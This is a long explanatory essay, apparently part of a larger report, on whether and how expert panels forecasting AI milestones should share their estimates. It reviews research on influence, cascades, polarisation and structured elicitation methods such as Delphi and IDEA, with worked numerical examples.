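Real discussions are less orderly, and the same people speak and revise repeatedly. Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, model this as a series of speaking rounds. In each round one person states her current estimate, and every listener moves part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (speaker's estimate − old estimate)

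The weight w is 0 for a listener who ignores the speaker and 1 for one who adopts the speaker's number.

In a hypothetical panel, five experts have private answers of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 hours, with w = 0.4 throughout. The median is 6 hours and the range is 18 hours.

| | Answers after one round | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 2, 4, 6, 8, 20 | 6 | 18 |
| The 20 speaks first | 9.2, 10.4, 11.6, 12.8, 20 | 11.6 | 10.8 |
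| The 2 speaks first | 2, 3.2, 4.4, 5.6, 12.8 | 4.4 | 10.8 |
| The 6 speaks first | 3.6, 4.8, 6, 7.2, 14.4 | 6 | 10.8 |

The final median varies from 4.4 to 11.6 depending on who speaks first, but the range of answers always shrinks by 40%. An organiser who sees only that the experts have moved closer together can't tell who spoke first.

A second speaker doesn't undo the effect. Suppose the expert who began at 20 speaks first, followed by the one who began at 2. By then the second expert has moved to 9.2, so the others hear that number and never learn that her private answer was 2. The median falls only to 10.6. If the same two people speak in the opposite order, the median finishes at 7.8.

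Someone who hears one estimate as good as their own should move halfway towards it. Moving too far does harm over repeated rounds, because later estimates already reflect earlier ones. In simulations of three equally skilled people, Moussaïd and colleagues found that groups did best when members gave the estimate they heard a weight of only about 0.2.

Their simulations also show an advantage to speaking late. Early speakers have more influence on the current discussion, but a person who waits can blend the others' estimates into her own before speaking, so her first public estimate tends to be more accurate than her private one. Over a series of discussions, the others come to think she is unusually accurate and give her more weight. This could matter for a panel that meets every few months, although the researchers did not test it on real people. The model also gives weights to people and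 not to their arguments, so a strong argument from someone with little weight has little effect.

### Status, talking and stubbornness

Some deference is sensible. When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated groups of one good and two bad estimators, the groups did best when the bad estimators gave the good one's answer a weight of 0.9 and the good one ignored theirs. But a real panel has to guess which of its members are good estimators.

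A panel can also lose accuracy when its best expert speaks first. Suppose that in the voting model the first expert is right 75% of the time and the other ten are each right 70% of the time. The second expert follows her even when his own evidence disagrees, because hers is better, and so does everyone else. The panel is then right 75% of the time, no more often than she is alone, whereas a secret majority vote would be right about 93% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least accurate people to decide first, though they find it hard to see how that order would arise by itself. They also concede that one person rarely decides everything, as happens in the model. More realistically, the first speaker has more influence than her knowledge warrants.

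People can also influence a group through traits that have little to do with knowledge, such as talkativeness. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, had 100 groups of 20 strangers discuss numerical questions in an online chat for three minutes, and reanalysed an earlier chat experiment. In both sets of data, the group's average was more likely to move towards the truth when the most talkative person's private estimate was on the same side of the group's initial average as the truth. Talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else, with correlations between talking and accuracy of −0.01 and 0.05.

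Stubborn people also gain influence, because they keep their forecasts while others revise theirs. In the example, if the expert who says 20 never changes his forecast, the other four might still move theirs 40% of the way towards that of whoever is speaking. They will then all eventually reach 20, as long as he keeps speaking.

There is less direct evidence on status. Becker and colleagues counted messages among anonymous strangers and did not measure status, though they expect it to have stronger effects in organisations. Navajas, Armand and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, asked groups of five students to price paintings, discuss some of them over video and then price them all again. Groups whose members seemed to differ more in expertise did not converge more (correlation −0.05). But the experiment excluded people with serious art training,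 so there may have been little real expertise to defer to. A panel with a famous laboratory head and several of her former students could behave very differently.

### Polarisation and shared information

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. Moussaïd and colleagues treat it as an established effect of discussion, citing Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis. Their equation cannot move an answer outside the range of the original answers, because its weights lie between 0 and 1. They note that polarisation could arise if listeners overshoot the speaker's position or move away from speakers they reject.

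Whether a more extreme answer after discussion is a mistake depends on whether the experts relied on the same evidence. Suppose five experts each start from even odds and reach 70% from independent facts. Once they have pooled those facts, each should be about 99% sure. If all five reached 70% from the same report, they should still be at 70% after talking, and a panel that climbs to 95% has counted that report several times.

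A few talkative people can also make a group drift towards the majority side. If four of five experts give estimates below the group's average, a talkative member picked at random will be below it 80% of the time and will usually pull the average down. Becker and colleagues stress that the central individual, not the majority as such, determined the outcome in their discussions.

Panel members also tend to concentrate on what most of them already know and fail to share important private information. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this pattern in their summary of experiments that began with Stasser and Titus in 1985. Chance alone would produce much of it. Suppose each of five experts independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all five know has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵), because it is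 missed only if all five stay silent.

Suppose three shared facts suggest that a system will miss a milestone, while each of five experts also knows one private fact, equally strong, suggesting that it will succeed. Together they have five facts for success and three against. On average, though, about 2.5 of the facts against and 1.5 of those in favour come up in the discussion. Each expert leaves knowing all three facts against success and an average of 2.2 in favour, so the typical expert still predicts failure. Everyone has been honest, but the discussion has made the wrong answer seem well examined. This undercuts the main reason for bringing experts together, which is that one of them may know something the others don't.

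### Signs in the record

An organiser can look for these faults if she has a transcript and each expert's private first-round estimate.

| Fault | In the transcript | In before-and-after data |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Late voters agree without a reason of their own, or mention contrary evidence and agree anyway | Private votes are split, but the votes cast aloud all match the first few |
| Anchoring on the first number | Speakers present their answers as adjustments to the first one ("a bit lower than that") | Across many panels, final answers lie unusually close to the first speaker's private estimate |
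| Double counting | Speakers cite one another, or the same report, as separate support | Experts narrow their ranges although nobody has introduced a new source |
| Deference to status or talk | Experts drop an argument when a senior or talkative member objects, without hearing a reply to it | Most experts move towards one person, who barely moves |
| Polarisation | Nearly every argument supports the side that most members already favoured | The average moves further in its original direction |
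| Shared-information bias | The discussion keeps returning to facts that everybody knew | Written reasons from before the meeting contain relevant facts that nobody raised |

Each of these patterns has an innocent explanation. For example, if one expert has just described a result that the others had missed, most of them should move towards her forecast. The transcript shows whether they moved after hearing a new fact or only a number.

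A change in experts' answers after a discussion may not be due to the discussion. Navajas and colleagues had groups discuss only four of the eight paintings. Confidence rose by about the same amount on the discussed and undiscussed paintings, so the increase should not be credited to the discussion. The spread of estimates fell on both sets, but more on the discussed paintings. To estimate the effect of discussion, a panel organiser can include a few questions that the experts answer twice but never discuss, and subtract the change on those from the change on the rest.

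In that study, groups that disagreed more at the start also converged more (correlation 0.33). An especially large drop in spread may therefore reflect how far apart the experts began more than how persuasive the arguments were.

The cleanest way to test whether early answers influence a panel is to choose the first speaker at random, over many panels or many questions, and compare her private estimate with the final median. The two should be related only as much as her small share in a fair average would explain. A stronger relation means that speaking order is affecting the forecast. A single discussion can't provide this test, because it has only one first speaker and the panel hears her number and her reasons together.

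## Deciding whether experts should see each other's answers

An organiser can remove the effect of speaking order by collecting everyone's answers privately and then showing them all at once, but she still has to decide whether to show them at all. Researchers have tested the effect of sharing answers mostly by asking people factual questions, letting some of them see or discuss the others' answers, and then asking again. Some of the results favour keeping answers separate and others favour sharing them.

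### Seeing numbers without reasons

The best-known result against sharing answers comes from Lorenz and colleagues. Over five rounds, seeing other people's answers made their 144 students more confident and their answers more alike, without significantly improving accuracy. Open social pressure can't explain this, because the students sat in separate cubicles, never spoke, and earned money only for answers close to the truth. Nor can second thoughts, because students who answered five times without seeing others' answers barely changed as a group.

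The researchers measured how well each group's twelve answers surrounded the truth by counting inwards from both ends. A group scored 6 if half its answers were below the truth and half above, and 0 if the truth lay outside their range. Feedback lowered the score by about one point, so someone using the answers to set a range would have had to include one more at each end to be as sure of covering the truth as without feedback.

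The finding about accuracy is less certain than the finding about diversity. The researchers had only 24 sets of group answers for each kind of feedback, four per question, so they could have missed a modest improvement. They attribute the slight fall in the group's error to the particular questions they used. On these, the plain average that students saw was usually too high and the typical answer was too low, so moving towards the average brought people closer to the truth.

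When students knew that others would see their answers, even their first answers tended to be less spread out, mainly on the questions about crime. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people may avoid extreme answers if they expect an audience. An expert may be similarly cautious in her private first-round estimate if she knows the other experts will see it later.

In a much larger test, reported in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions, ranging from the weight of objects to the chances of political events. Some participants answered without seeing anyone else's answers. Others first saw the three latest answers, three answers from the most confident people, or the running consensus. The consensus was the median so far for numerical questions and the most popular choices for multiple-choice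 ones.

Seeing a few individual answers made no clear difference. Seeing the consensus lowered the crowd's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 72% to 67%. On numerical questions, the crowd's answer beat 66% of people in the control group when nobody saw other answers, but only 63% when people saw the consensus. Its average relative error, however, was slightly smaller with the consensus (0.19 compared with 0.22). These results can differ because a ranking doesn't reflect the size of each error. The evidence that seeing the consensus does harm is therefore clearer for multiple-choice questions than for numerical ones.

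The first three people to answer a question never saw anyone else's answers. When those three happened to do poorly, crowds that saw individual answers recovered, but crowds that saw the running consensus did not. A running consensus tends to reinforce itself, because each person who moves towards it makes it look better supported to the next.

### Exchange among equals

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a benefit from exchanging only numbers. Participants looked at pictures and estimated, for example, the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. In 13 groups of 40, each person was linked to four others. People answered alone, saw the average of those four people's answers, and revised twice. Another 320 people, in eight groups, revised twice without seeing anyone else's answers.

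| Average, in standard deviations of the first answers | Equal influence, before | Equal influence, after | No exchange, before | No exchange, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Error of the group's mean | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Error of individuals | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Error fell in 12 of the 13 groups, by about 11% on average, while the spread of answers fell by about 43%. The error of the mean was typically smaller than one standard deviation of the answers before the exchange and larger afterwards. So even in an experiment that favours exchange, the groups looked more certain afterwards than their accuracy justified.

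If everyone moved the same fraction of the way towards the average, the average would not change. It improved because people who were further from the truth tended to revise more, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours. Suppose the truth is 6 and three people answer 4, 6 and 14, which average 8. The first moves a quarter of the way to 8, the second stays put, and the third moves halfway. Their answers are now 5, 6 and 11, which average 7.3. The second person has gained extra weight by not moving, even though nobody has identified her as the best estimator.

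Becker and colleagues also arranged 13 groups as star networks, with 39 people in each seeing only one central person's answer. If that person's first answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. If it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The researchers could not have chosen better central people in advance, because accuracy on one type of question barely predicted accuracy on another (average correlations of 0.03 and 0.04). A panel on AI may include people who are better across many questions, but its organiser would need a record of past forecasts to find them.

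### A minute of discussion in small groups

People in these experiments could not explain their numbers, but *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people could talk. The 5,180 participants were at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and followed instructions from the stage. Working alone, they first had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer, and a sixth person wrote down the results. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

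The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete records, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. More separate answers would not have matched this accuracy, because averaging does not remove errors that people share. The agreed answers were less biased than the averages of the same groups' first answers, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.03).

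Answering a second time does not explain the improvement, since it reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on the questions that groups did not discuss. Missing records are a bigger worry, because fewer than a third of the groups had complete records, and those groups may have been more careful than the rest. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with 100 students, the average of four groups' answers was again more accurate than the average of all the first answers from the auditorium.

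The groups' agreed answers were better than the average of their members' first answers only once there were three groups. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but further apart between groups, so a single group's answer was risky to rely on alone but useful in an average. Taking one revised answer from each of several groups, instead of all the answers from a few groups, reduced the error by a further 26%.

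Averaging the answers that people gave privately after the discussion was more accurate overall than averaging the answers their groups agreed on, though this varied by question. An organiser can therefore let experts talk and still collect a separate final estimate from each.

### Why the results conflict

*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) identifies centralisation, the degree to which a few people hold most of the influence, as the key network property behind a crowd's accuracy. This explains why the star groups were so unpredictable. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) shows that concentrated influence can help or harm accuracy, depending on how the first answers are distributed.

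They model a group's answer after exchange as

final answer = ω × one person's first answer + (1 − ω) × average of all first answers

where ω is 0 if everyone has equal influence and 1 if one person decides everything. Suppose five experts answer 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 and the truth is 6. The plain average is 10, because the 30 pulls it up, so the error is 4. With ω at one third, the final answer depends on who has the extra influence.

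| Influential person's first answer | Group's final answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 16.7 | 10.7 |

The group improves in four cases out of five. An extreme answer can dominate a plain average, but the person who gave it is unlikely to be the one with extra influence. If the answers had no long tail and were already centred on the truth, giving anyone extra weight could only make the group less accurate.

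Almaatouq and colleagues tested this idea on data from four published experiments, with 2,885 people and 687 group estimates. They checked whether a bell curve or a long-tailed distribution better fitted the first answers to each question. Groups with more concentrated influence had smaller errors on the long-tailed questions, which were the majority, and larger errors on the others. Experiments that used different questions could therefore easily reach opposite conclusions about whether exchange helps.

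This doesn't make a dominant speaker a good idea, even for long-tailed answers. In the example, the average error across the five cases is still 4, and the average squared error rises from 16 to 27.6 because the error in one case is so large. Almaatouq and colleagues measure success in their theory by the chance of coming closer to the truth, and they acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the measure used. They also compare against a plain average. The median of the five separate answers is 6, which is exactly right and requires no exchange between the experts. Where a few extreme answers are the only problem, changing the formula for combining answers is safer than hoping that the right person talks most.

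Open discussion concentrates influence without anyone planning it. In the chat experiment by Becker and colleagues, talkative people had more influence on their groups but were not more accurate. Another 100 groups of 20 had the same amount of time but exchanged only numbers, revising their estimates over four rounds. Neither format reliably made the average more accurate. It improved in 54% of the discussions and 45% of the numerical exchanges, and both differences from 50% could be due to chance.

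The researchers split the groups by the proportion of people whose first answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth. When this was more than half, discussion improved the average in 69% of groups, and when it was less than half, in only 40%. The effect of numerical exchange depended much less on this proportion. These results fit the tendency of talkative members to pull a group towards the side most members are on.

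This is hard to use in advance when experts forecast dates for AI milestones. Suppose five experts give medians of 2030, 2032, 2034, 2040 and 2060, with a mean of 2039. If the milestone arrives in 2033, three of the five are on the same side of the mean as the true date, and a dominant speaker will probably make the mean more accurate. If it arrives in 2050, only two are, and a dominant speaker will probably make the mean less accurate. The organiser can see that the answers have a long late tail, but cannot know whether the milestone will arrive before or after the mean.

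The weak result for numerical exchange also qualifies the earlier 12 successes out of 13. In the chat study, as in the picture experiment, groups tended to improve when the more accurate people stuck to their answers, and got worse when the less accurate people did. Exchanging numbers among equals therefore helps only when the more stubborn people know more, which isn't always the case.

One would expect that sign to fail on questions that invite confident mistakes. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a laboratory version of anonymous, repeated group estimation. The groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to give a confident wrong answer, which is different from how hard the question was. Most of the learning came from people who had said they were undecided. Simoiu and colleagues cite a similar result from Koriat, who found that group deliberation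 improved answers when individuals did better than chance and made them worse when individuals did worse than chance.

### What productive groups talk about

Discussions also differ in content. A group asked for the height of the Eiffel Tower can compare its members' guesses and settle on a number in the middle. It can also reason that the tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building and that each storey is about 3.5 metres high, which gives 350 metres, close to the true figure. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues call the second approach collective Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi (*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, 2026).

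In one study, 500 people in 125 chatroom groups of four answered general-knowledge questions. The groups' agreed answers had a normalised error of 0.72, against 1.18 for the averages of the same groups' first answers. Ten raters then read the conversations and scored how much each group had combined its guesses and how much it had broken the problem into parts. Groups mostly did one or the other. Those that broke the problem into parts had smaller errors, although their first answers were no more accurate. The correlation was weak (−0.20), so many groups did not fit this pattern.

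A correlation could also arise because better groups choose better methods, so in a second study of 240 people the researchers told some groups to break the problem down and others to combine their guesses. The groups that broke it down did better. In a third study, of 160 people, breaking the problem down helped groups more than individuals working alone. These studies are better evidence for letting people talk than the auditorium experiment, because its organisers had no record of what the groups said. The students who repeated that experiment did report that they mainly shared arguments and reasoned together, rating this description of their discussions 7.7 out of 10.

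Equal participation may have helped too. In the first study, the more accurate and more confident members contributed about as many messages as the others. One person has less room to take over a group of four than a group of 20, which may partly explain why these chats worked better than the larger ones.

The same approach suits some AI questions. Suppose a panel wants to know when AI systems will reliably complete software tasks that take a person 160 hours, and current systems manage tasks of 10 hours. Task length must double four times, so a group that thinks each doubling will take between four and eight months would answer 16 to 32 months. Experts who disagreed about the date now know that they disagree about the doubling time, and can look at the evidence for it. But if every group takes its doubling time from the same chart, their answers will agree closely and share any error in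 the chart.

### Forecasting teams and prediction markets

Most of these questions had answers that somebody could look up, but forecasting questions do not, and people can keep learning about them until the event happens. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) extended his network experiments to financial forecasts. He concludes that exchanging answers can make both individuals and the group more accurate under the right conditions, but warns that these are separate improvements. Everyone on a panel can become more accurate while the panel's average stays the same.

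The largest tests on real forecasts come from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that took part in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports that volunteers randomly assigned to online teams were more accurate than those assigned to forecast alone. Team members could share news and argue about reasons, and the project scored them as events resolved, so they found out which arguments had held up. The project also put its most accurate forecasters from the first year, about the top 2%, into separate teams. These elite teams did better still, but much of that advantage reflects who was in them, so it shouldn't count as evidence that discussion helps forecasters in general.

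A prediction market is another way to share information. Participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. Everyone sees the price, but nobody has to explain a trade. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared such markets with polls in which people stated probabilities, alone or in teams. More than 2,400 people were randomly assigned to a method and forecast 261 events over two seasons.

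The market price beat the plain average of the polled forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then corrected for systematic under- or overconfidence. Polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions. This supports exchange within teams when it is combined with these steps, but an organiser who left out the weighting would have no assurance of beating a market.

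Laboratory comparisons of whole methods show smaller differences. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi, and prediction markets on an estimation task* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2011), 227 people estimated ten percentages, with 11 groups using each method. In a nominal group, people write down estimates alone, discuss them, and then estimate again alone. In a Delphi exercise, they give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see a summary between rounds. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi beat face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. Prediction markets did worse than face-to-face meetings on three questions and better on none.

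Only Delphi beat the average of the participants' separate first estimates, so most of the organising effort did little to improve accuracy. The participants still preferred talking in person and liked the markets least. However, the task gave nobody private information to share, so it didn't test the main strength of meetings. The results apply fairly well to a panel whose members have all read the same reports, but poorly if somebody on the panel has seen an unpublished evaluation.

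### Why public platforms hide the crowd's forecast

Public forecasting websites face this choice continually because new people keep arriving at old questions. Metaculus, a site where anyone can forecast and see the community's combined answer, hides that answer for a while after a question opens. It says it does this to stop the first few predictions from influencing later ones too much. Simoiu and colleagues' experiment supports the policy, since their running consensus was harmful when it was based on three poor answers.

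Collecting more forecasts before experts see each other's answers makes it less likely that the first average they see is far off. If errors are independent, the typical error of an average of 3 forecasts is 58% of that of a single forecast, and for 30 forecasts it is 18%. The gain is smaller when people share sources. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the figures are 73% and 57%, so much of the error remains even after a long wait.

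Hiding the forecast also has drawbacks. A forecaster who misreads the question and answers 90% can't see that everyone else is at 5%. Casual visitors who only want the combined answer have to wait for it. After the site reveals that answer, each new forecaster adds less independent evidence. A site or panel that wants both an independent forecast and an updated one can save the combined answer from the hidden period and publish it next to the current one. If it wants to help latecomers sooner, Simoiu and colleagues' results suggest that showing a few individual answers is safer than showing the consensus.

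### From trivia and geopolitics to AI

Exchanging answers worked among equals because the more accurate people held firm, and that is the part least likely to carry over to AI forecasts. Someone who has counted sweets in jars, or who knows roughly how tall a tower is, has some basis for knowing when to hold firm. An expert who forecasts AI for 2040 has never seen how a forecast of that kind turned out. She may hold firm because she knows more, because she has taken a public position, or because she works at a company whose plans depend on the answer. If holding firm is unrelated to accuracy, exchanging numbers will narrow the panel's range without improving its average.

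Geopolitical forecasters also had the advantage that their questions typically closed within months, so teams could learn whom to trust and researchers could give good forecasters more weight. An AI panel can imitate this with questions about next year's benchmark results or product releases. It is unknown whether people who do well on those questions also do well at forecasting dates decades away. Updating quickly on the news, for example, gives a team little advantage on a question whose decisive news is fifteen years off. Weights based on short-term questions therefore deserve less confidence when applied to long-term ones.

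If twenty experts have all read the same paper, each gains almost nothing from seeing nineteen more numbers derived from it, and may wrongly take the agreement as confirmation. But the panel also has less diversity to lose by sharing answers. Exchange is still valuable for information that only a few people have, such as a failed training run, an unpublished test or knowledge of how a benchmark was built. Strangers estimating the height of a monument in a trivia experiment have little information of this kind, so such experiments may understate what a good discussion among AI experts could add. In practice, company staff often can't reveal these facts, and without them they can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust their forecasts.

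AI experts also fall into recognisable camps, some expecting rapid change and others expecting stagnation. Seeing each other's answers might harden these camps, but evidence from politics is mildly reassuring. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which social influence made groups more accurate and less polarised despite their political biases. The questions in that experiment had known answers, though, and experts who disagree about 2040 can't yet look up who is right.

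This evidence doesn't give a reliable estimate of the benefit or harm of exchange between experts in AI forecasting. The trivia experiments had conflicting results on whether exchange helps or hurts, and the geopolitical experiments combined it with training, scores and statistical weighting. The experiments are more useful for choosing a procedure than for adjusting a forecast. For example, it would be unjustified to assume that discussion will reduce a panel's error in forecasting AI by 11% or 49%.

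### When to keep answers separate and when to share them

Separate answers are better when the experts would see only each other's numbers and all rely on much the same public evidence. They also suit questions with a few fixed options, where showing the consensus did the clearest harm, and panels in which a senior figure is likely to do most of the talking. Separate answers also help if the reader mainly wants to know how far experts disagree, because exchanging views removes much of the disagreement. They are better, too, for questions on which the whole field may be confidently wrong. Nobody can identify these with certainty, but a question is a candidate if nearly everyone is sure of the answer and nobody can point to a past success.

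Letting experts exchange answers and reasons is worthwhile when they have different information and are free to explain it. It also helps when the question splits into parts that people can check, or when the written reasons show that some experts have misunderstood the question. Exchange is more useful when feedback is fast, because the experts can learn whose arguments to trust. If their answers differ and their reasons don't explain why, even a short discussion can show whether they disagree about a fact, a definition or what will happen.

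How to arrange the exchange depends partly on the size of the panel. A panel of 20 can split into four groups of five that talk separately, which keeps one persuasive mistake from reaching everyone. In the auditorium experiment, the advantage of agreed answers appeared only with three or more groups, so there is less reason to expect it from a panel of eight or ten, which can form at most two groups of five.

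An organiser who collects separate answers first can still share them after reading the experts' reasons, but she can't get independent answers from experts who have already seen the group's. If she is unsure whether to share, she can share the answers to a random half of the short-run questions, keep the rest separate, and see within a year or so which half had the more accurate forecasts.

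## Running a structured exchange between experts

An organiser who lets experts share their answers can still control what they see and when. Four established procedures for this are the Delphi method, the nominal group technique, the Sheffield method (SHELF) and the IDEA protocol. All four have each expert write down a first-round estimate before seeing anyone else's, so nobody can steer the opening answers by speaking first. They differ in what happens after that.

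### Four procedures

The Delphi method, developed at RAND in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart throughout. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe the usual steps in *Scalable Delphi*. Each expert reads the same briefing and sends the facilitator an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the areas of agreement and disagreement and the reasons given for outlying answers. The experts then revise in private, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Because the answers are anonymous, junior experts don't have to contradict senior ones in public. A review, *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), lists reduced social pressure as a major strength of the method. But experts can't question each other, and they learn only what the facilitator includes. If the summary gives a median without reasons, they can move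 towards it but can't assess the reasoning behind it.

In a nominal group, the experts meet and write down their answers before discussing them. Each expert presents her answer in turn, the group discusses them all, and everyone then votes or estimates again in private. Because everyone can see who holds which view, the technique does little to prevent experts from deferring to high-status members. Its main aim is to stop a few talkative people from deciding what the group considers. Giving everyone a turn also makes it more likely that a fact only one expert knows will come up.

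The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. The experts read a shared file of evidence, and each privately gives plausible limits, a median and quartiles for the quantity. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's numbers, shows the distributions together and leads a discussion of why they differ. The group then has to agree on one distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so experts can accept the group's distribution without giving up their own views. The agreed distribution can reflect the strength of the arguments, unlike an average of the separate answers. However, the experts build it aloud, so the first person to propose a number may anchor the others.

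Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017) set out the fourth procedure in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. The protocol grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and its initials stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. The experts clarify what the questions mean and privately give their first estimates. They then see how their estimates compare with the others' and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Finally, they estimate again in private, and a formula combines the second estimates. The discussion is meant to remove ambiguity, test reasoning and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree, and even someone who seemed to agree in the meeting can give a different estimate afterwards.

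| Procedure | What experts see after their first estimates | Names shown | Agreement required | Main fault it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | A summary of answers and reasons | No | No, though rounds often run until answers settle | Deference to status |
| Nominal group | Everyone's answers, presented in turn | Yes | No | A few people doing all the talking |
| SHELF | Everyone's judgements as curves | Usually | Yes, on one curve | A formula that ignores the arguments |
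| IDEA | Everyone's estimates, then a discussion | Codes can hide them on paper, but not in a live meeting | No | Misread questions and pressure to conform |

### How good the evidence is

Delphi has the longest record. Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments comparing it with other methods in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi was more accurate than the average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and these counts don't show how large the gains were. Graefe and Armstrong's later comparison, in which only Delphi beat the average of the first estimates, fits this pattern.

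Hemming and colleagues support IDEA by citing a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, in which adding a single discussion stage to a standard Delphi process improved accuracy. Much of this evidence comes from people who helped to develop IDEA, and it concerns geopolitical questions that resolved during the tournament. It is a fair reason to prefer IDEA to an unstructured meeting, but it doesn't show how much IDEA would improve a forecast of AI in 2040.

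There is less direct evidence for SHELF than for the other methods. Organisers tend to use it for quantities that nobody can measure yet, such as the long-term effect of a new medical treatment, so they can rarely check its estimates against the true value. The argument for SHELF rests mostly on the reasons for each of its steps.

### The four-part question

When IDEA asks about a quantity, each expert gives four numbers in this order:

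1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. her best guess
4. her confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

Hemming and colleagues chose the word "plausible" to discourage useless limits, such as 0% and 100% for a probability. The expert gives her limits first so that she doesn't anchor them on her best guess. She also chooses her own confidence level, because many experts find it hard to turn what they know into, say, an exact 5% quantile. If she gives ranges for ten similar quantities at 70% confidence, about seven of them should contain the truth. The guide suggests a floor of 50%, because a lower level implies that the truth is more likely to be outside her range than inside it, which is rarely what she believes. Earlier work cited in the guide found that the four-part format reduced overconfidence.

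For a single event, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of next year, the expert gives only her lowest, highest and best-guess probabilities. The protocol omits the fourth number, her confidence in that range, because few people can sensibly give the probability of a probability.

The format doesn't define "best guess". It could be the expert's mean, her median or the value she considers most likely, and these can differ by years for an AI milestone. An expert may think 2030 is the most likely year but have a median of 2034, because the milestone could come very late and can't come before today. An organiser who wants medians should ask for a median instead of a best guess.

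### Rescaling a range

Experts who choose their own confidence levels give ranges that aren't directly comparable, so the organiser has to convert them to a common level. A simple rule keeps the best guess fixed and stretches each side of the range in proportion to confidence. If L, H and B are the lowest value, the highest value and the best guess, c is the stated confidence and t is the target, then

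new lowest = B − (B − L) × t/c

new highest = B + (H − B) × t/c

Suppose an expert forecasts the longest software task, in hours of human work, that AI systems will reliably complete in two years. Her best guess is 20 hours, and she is 60% confident that the answer lies between 10 and 50. To convert this to a 90% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from her best guess to each end by 1.5 (90/60), which gives 5 to 65 hours. A colleague with the same best guess gives 5 to 60 hours at 95% confidence. His range is wider than her original one, but at 90% it becomes 5.8 to 57.9 hours, so he is slightly more certain than she is.

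Under the rule, every extra percentage point of confidence adds the same width, as if probability were spread evenly on each side of the best guess. Most people consider values near their best guess more likely than distant ones, so moving from 60% to 90% should widen the range by more. If each side followed a bell curve, the factor would be 1.95 instead of 1.5, and the range would be about 0.5 to 79 hours. Applying the proportional rule to ratios instead of differences, which may suit task lengths better, gives about 7 to 79 hours. The rule can also produce impossible values. If the expert's lowest value at 60% confidence had been 5 hours, the rescaled value would be −2.5 hours, and the organiser would have to replace it with zero.

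All these versions also assume that the expert's stated confidence is accurate. If the ranges she calls 60% contain the truth only 40% of the time, the proportional rule should have used a factor of 2.25. An organiser can limit this problem by choosing a target confidence level close to those most experts gave, and by publishing the original ranges next to the rescaled ones.

### A two-hour trial of IDEA

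Two studies from 2025 used IDEA to turn AI benchmark results into estimates of cyber risk. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) report the first, a pilot, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Cybersecurity experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest one an AI system could solve and estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to that system would succeed in creating malware. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks.

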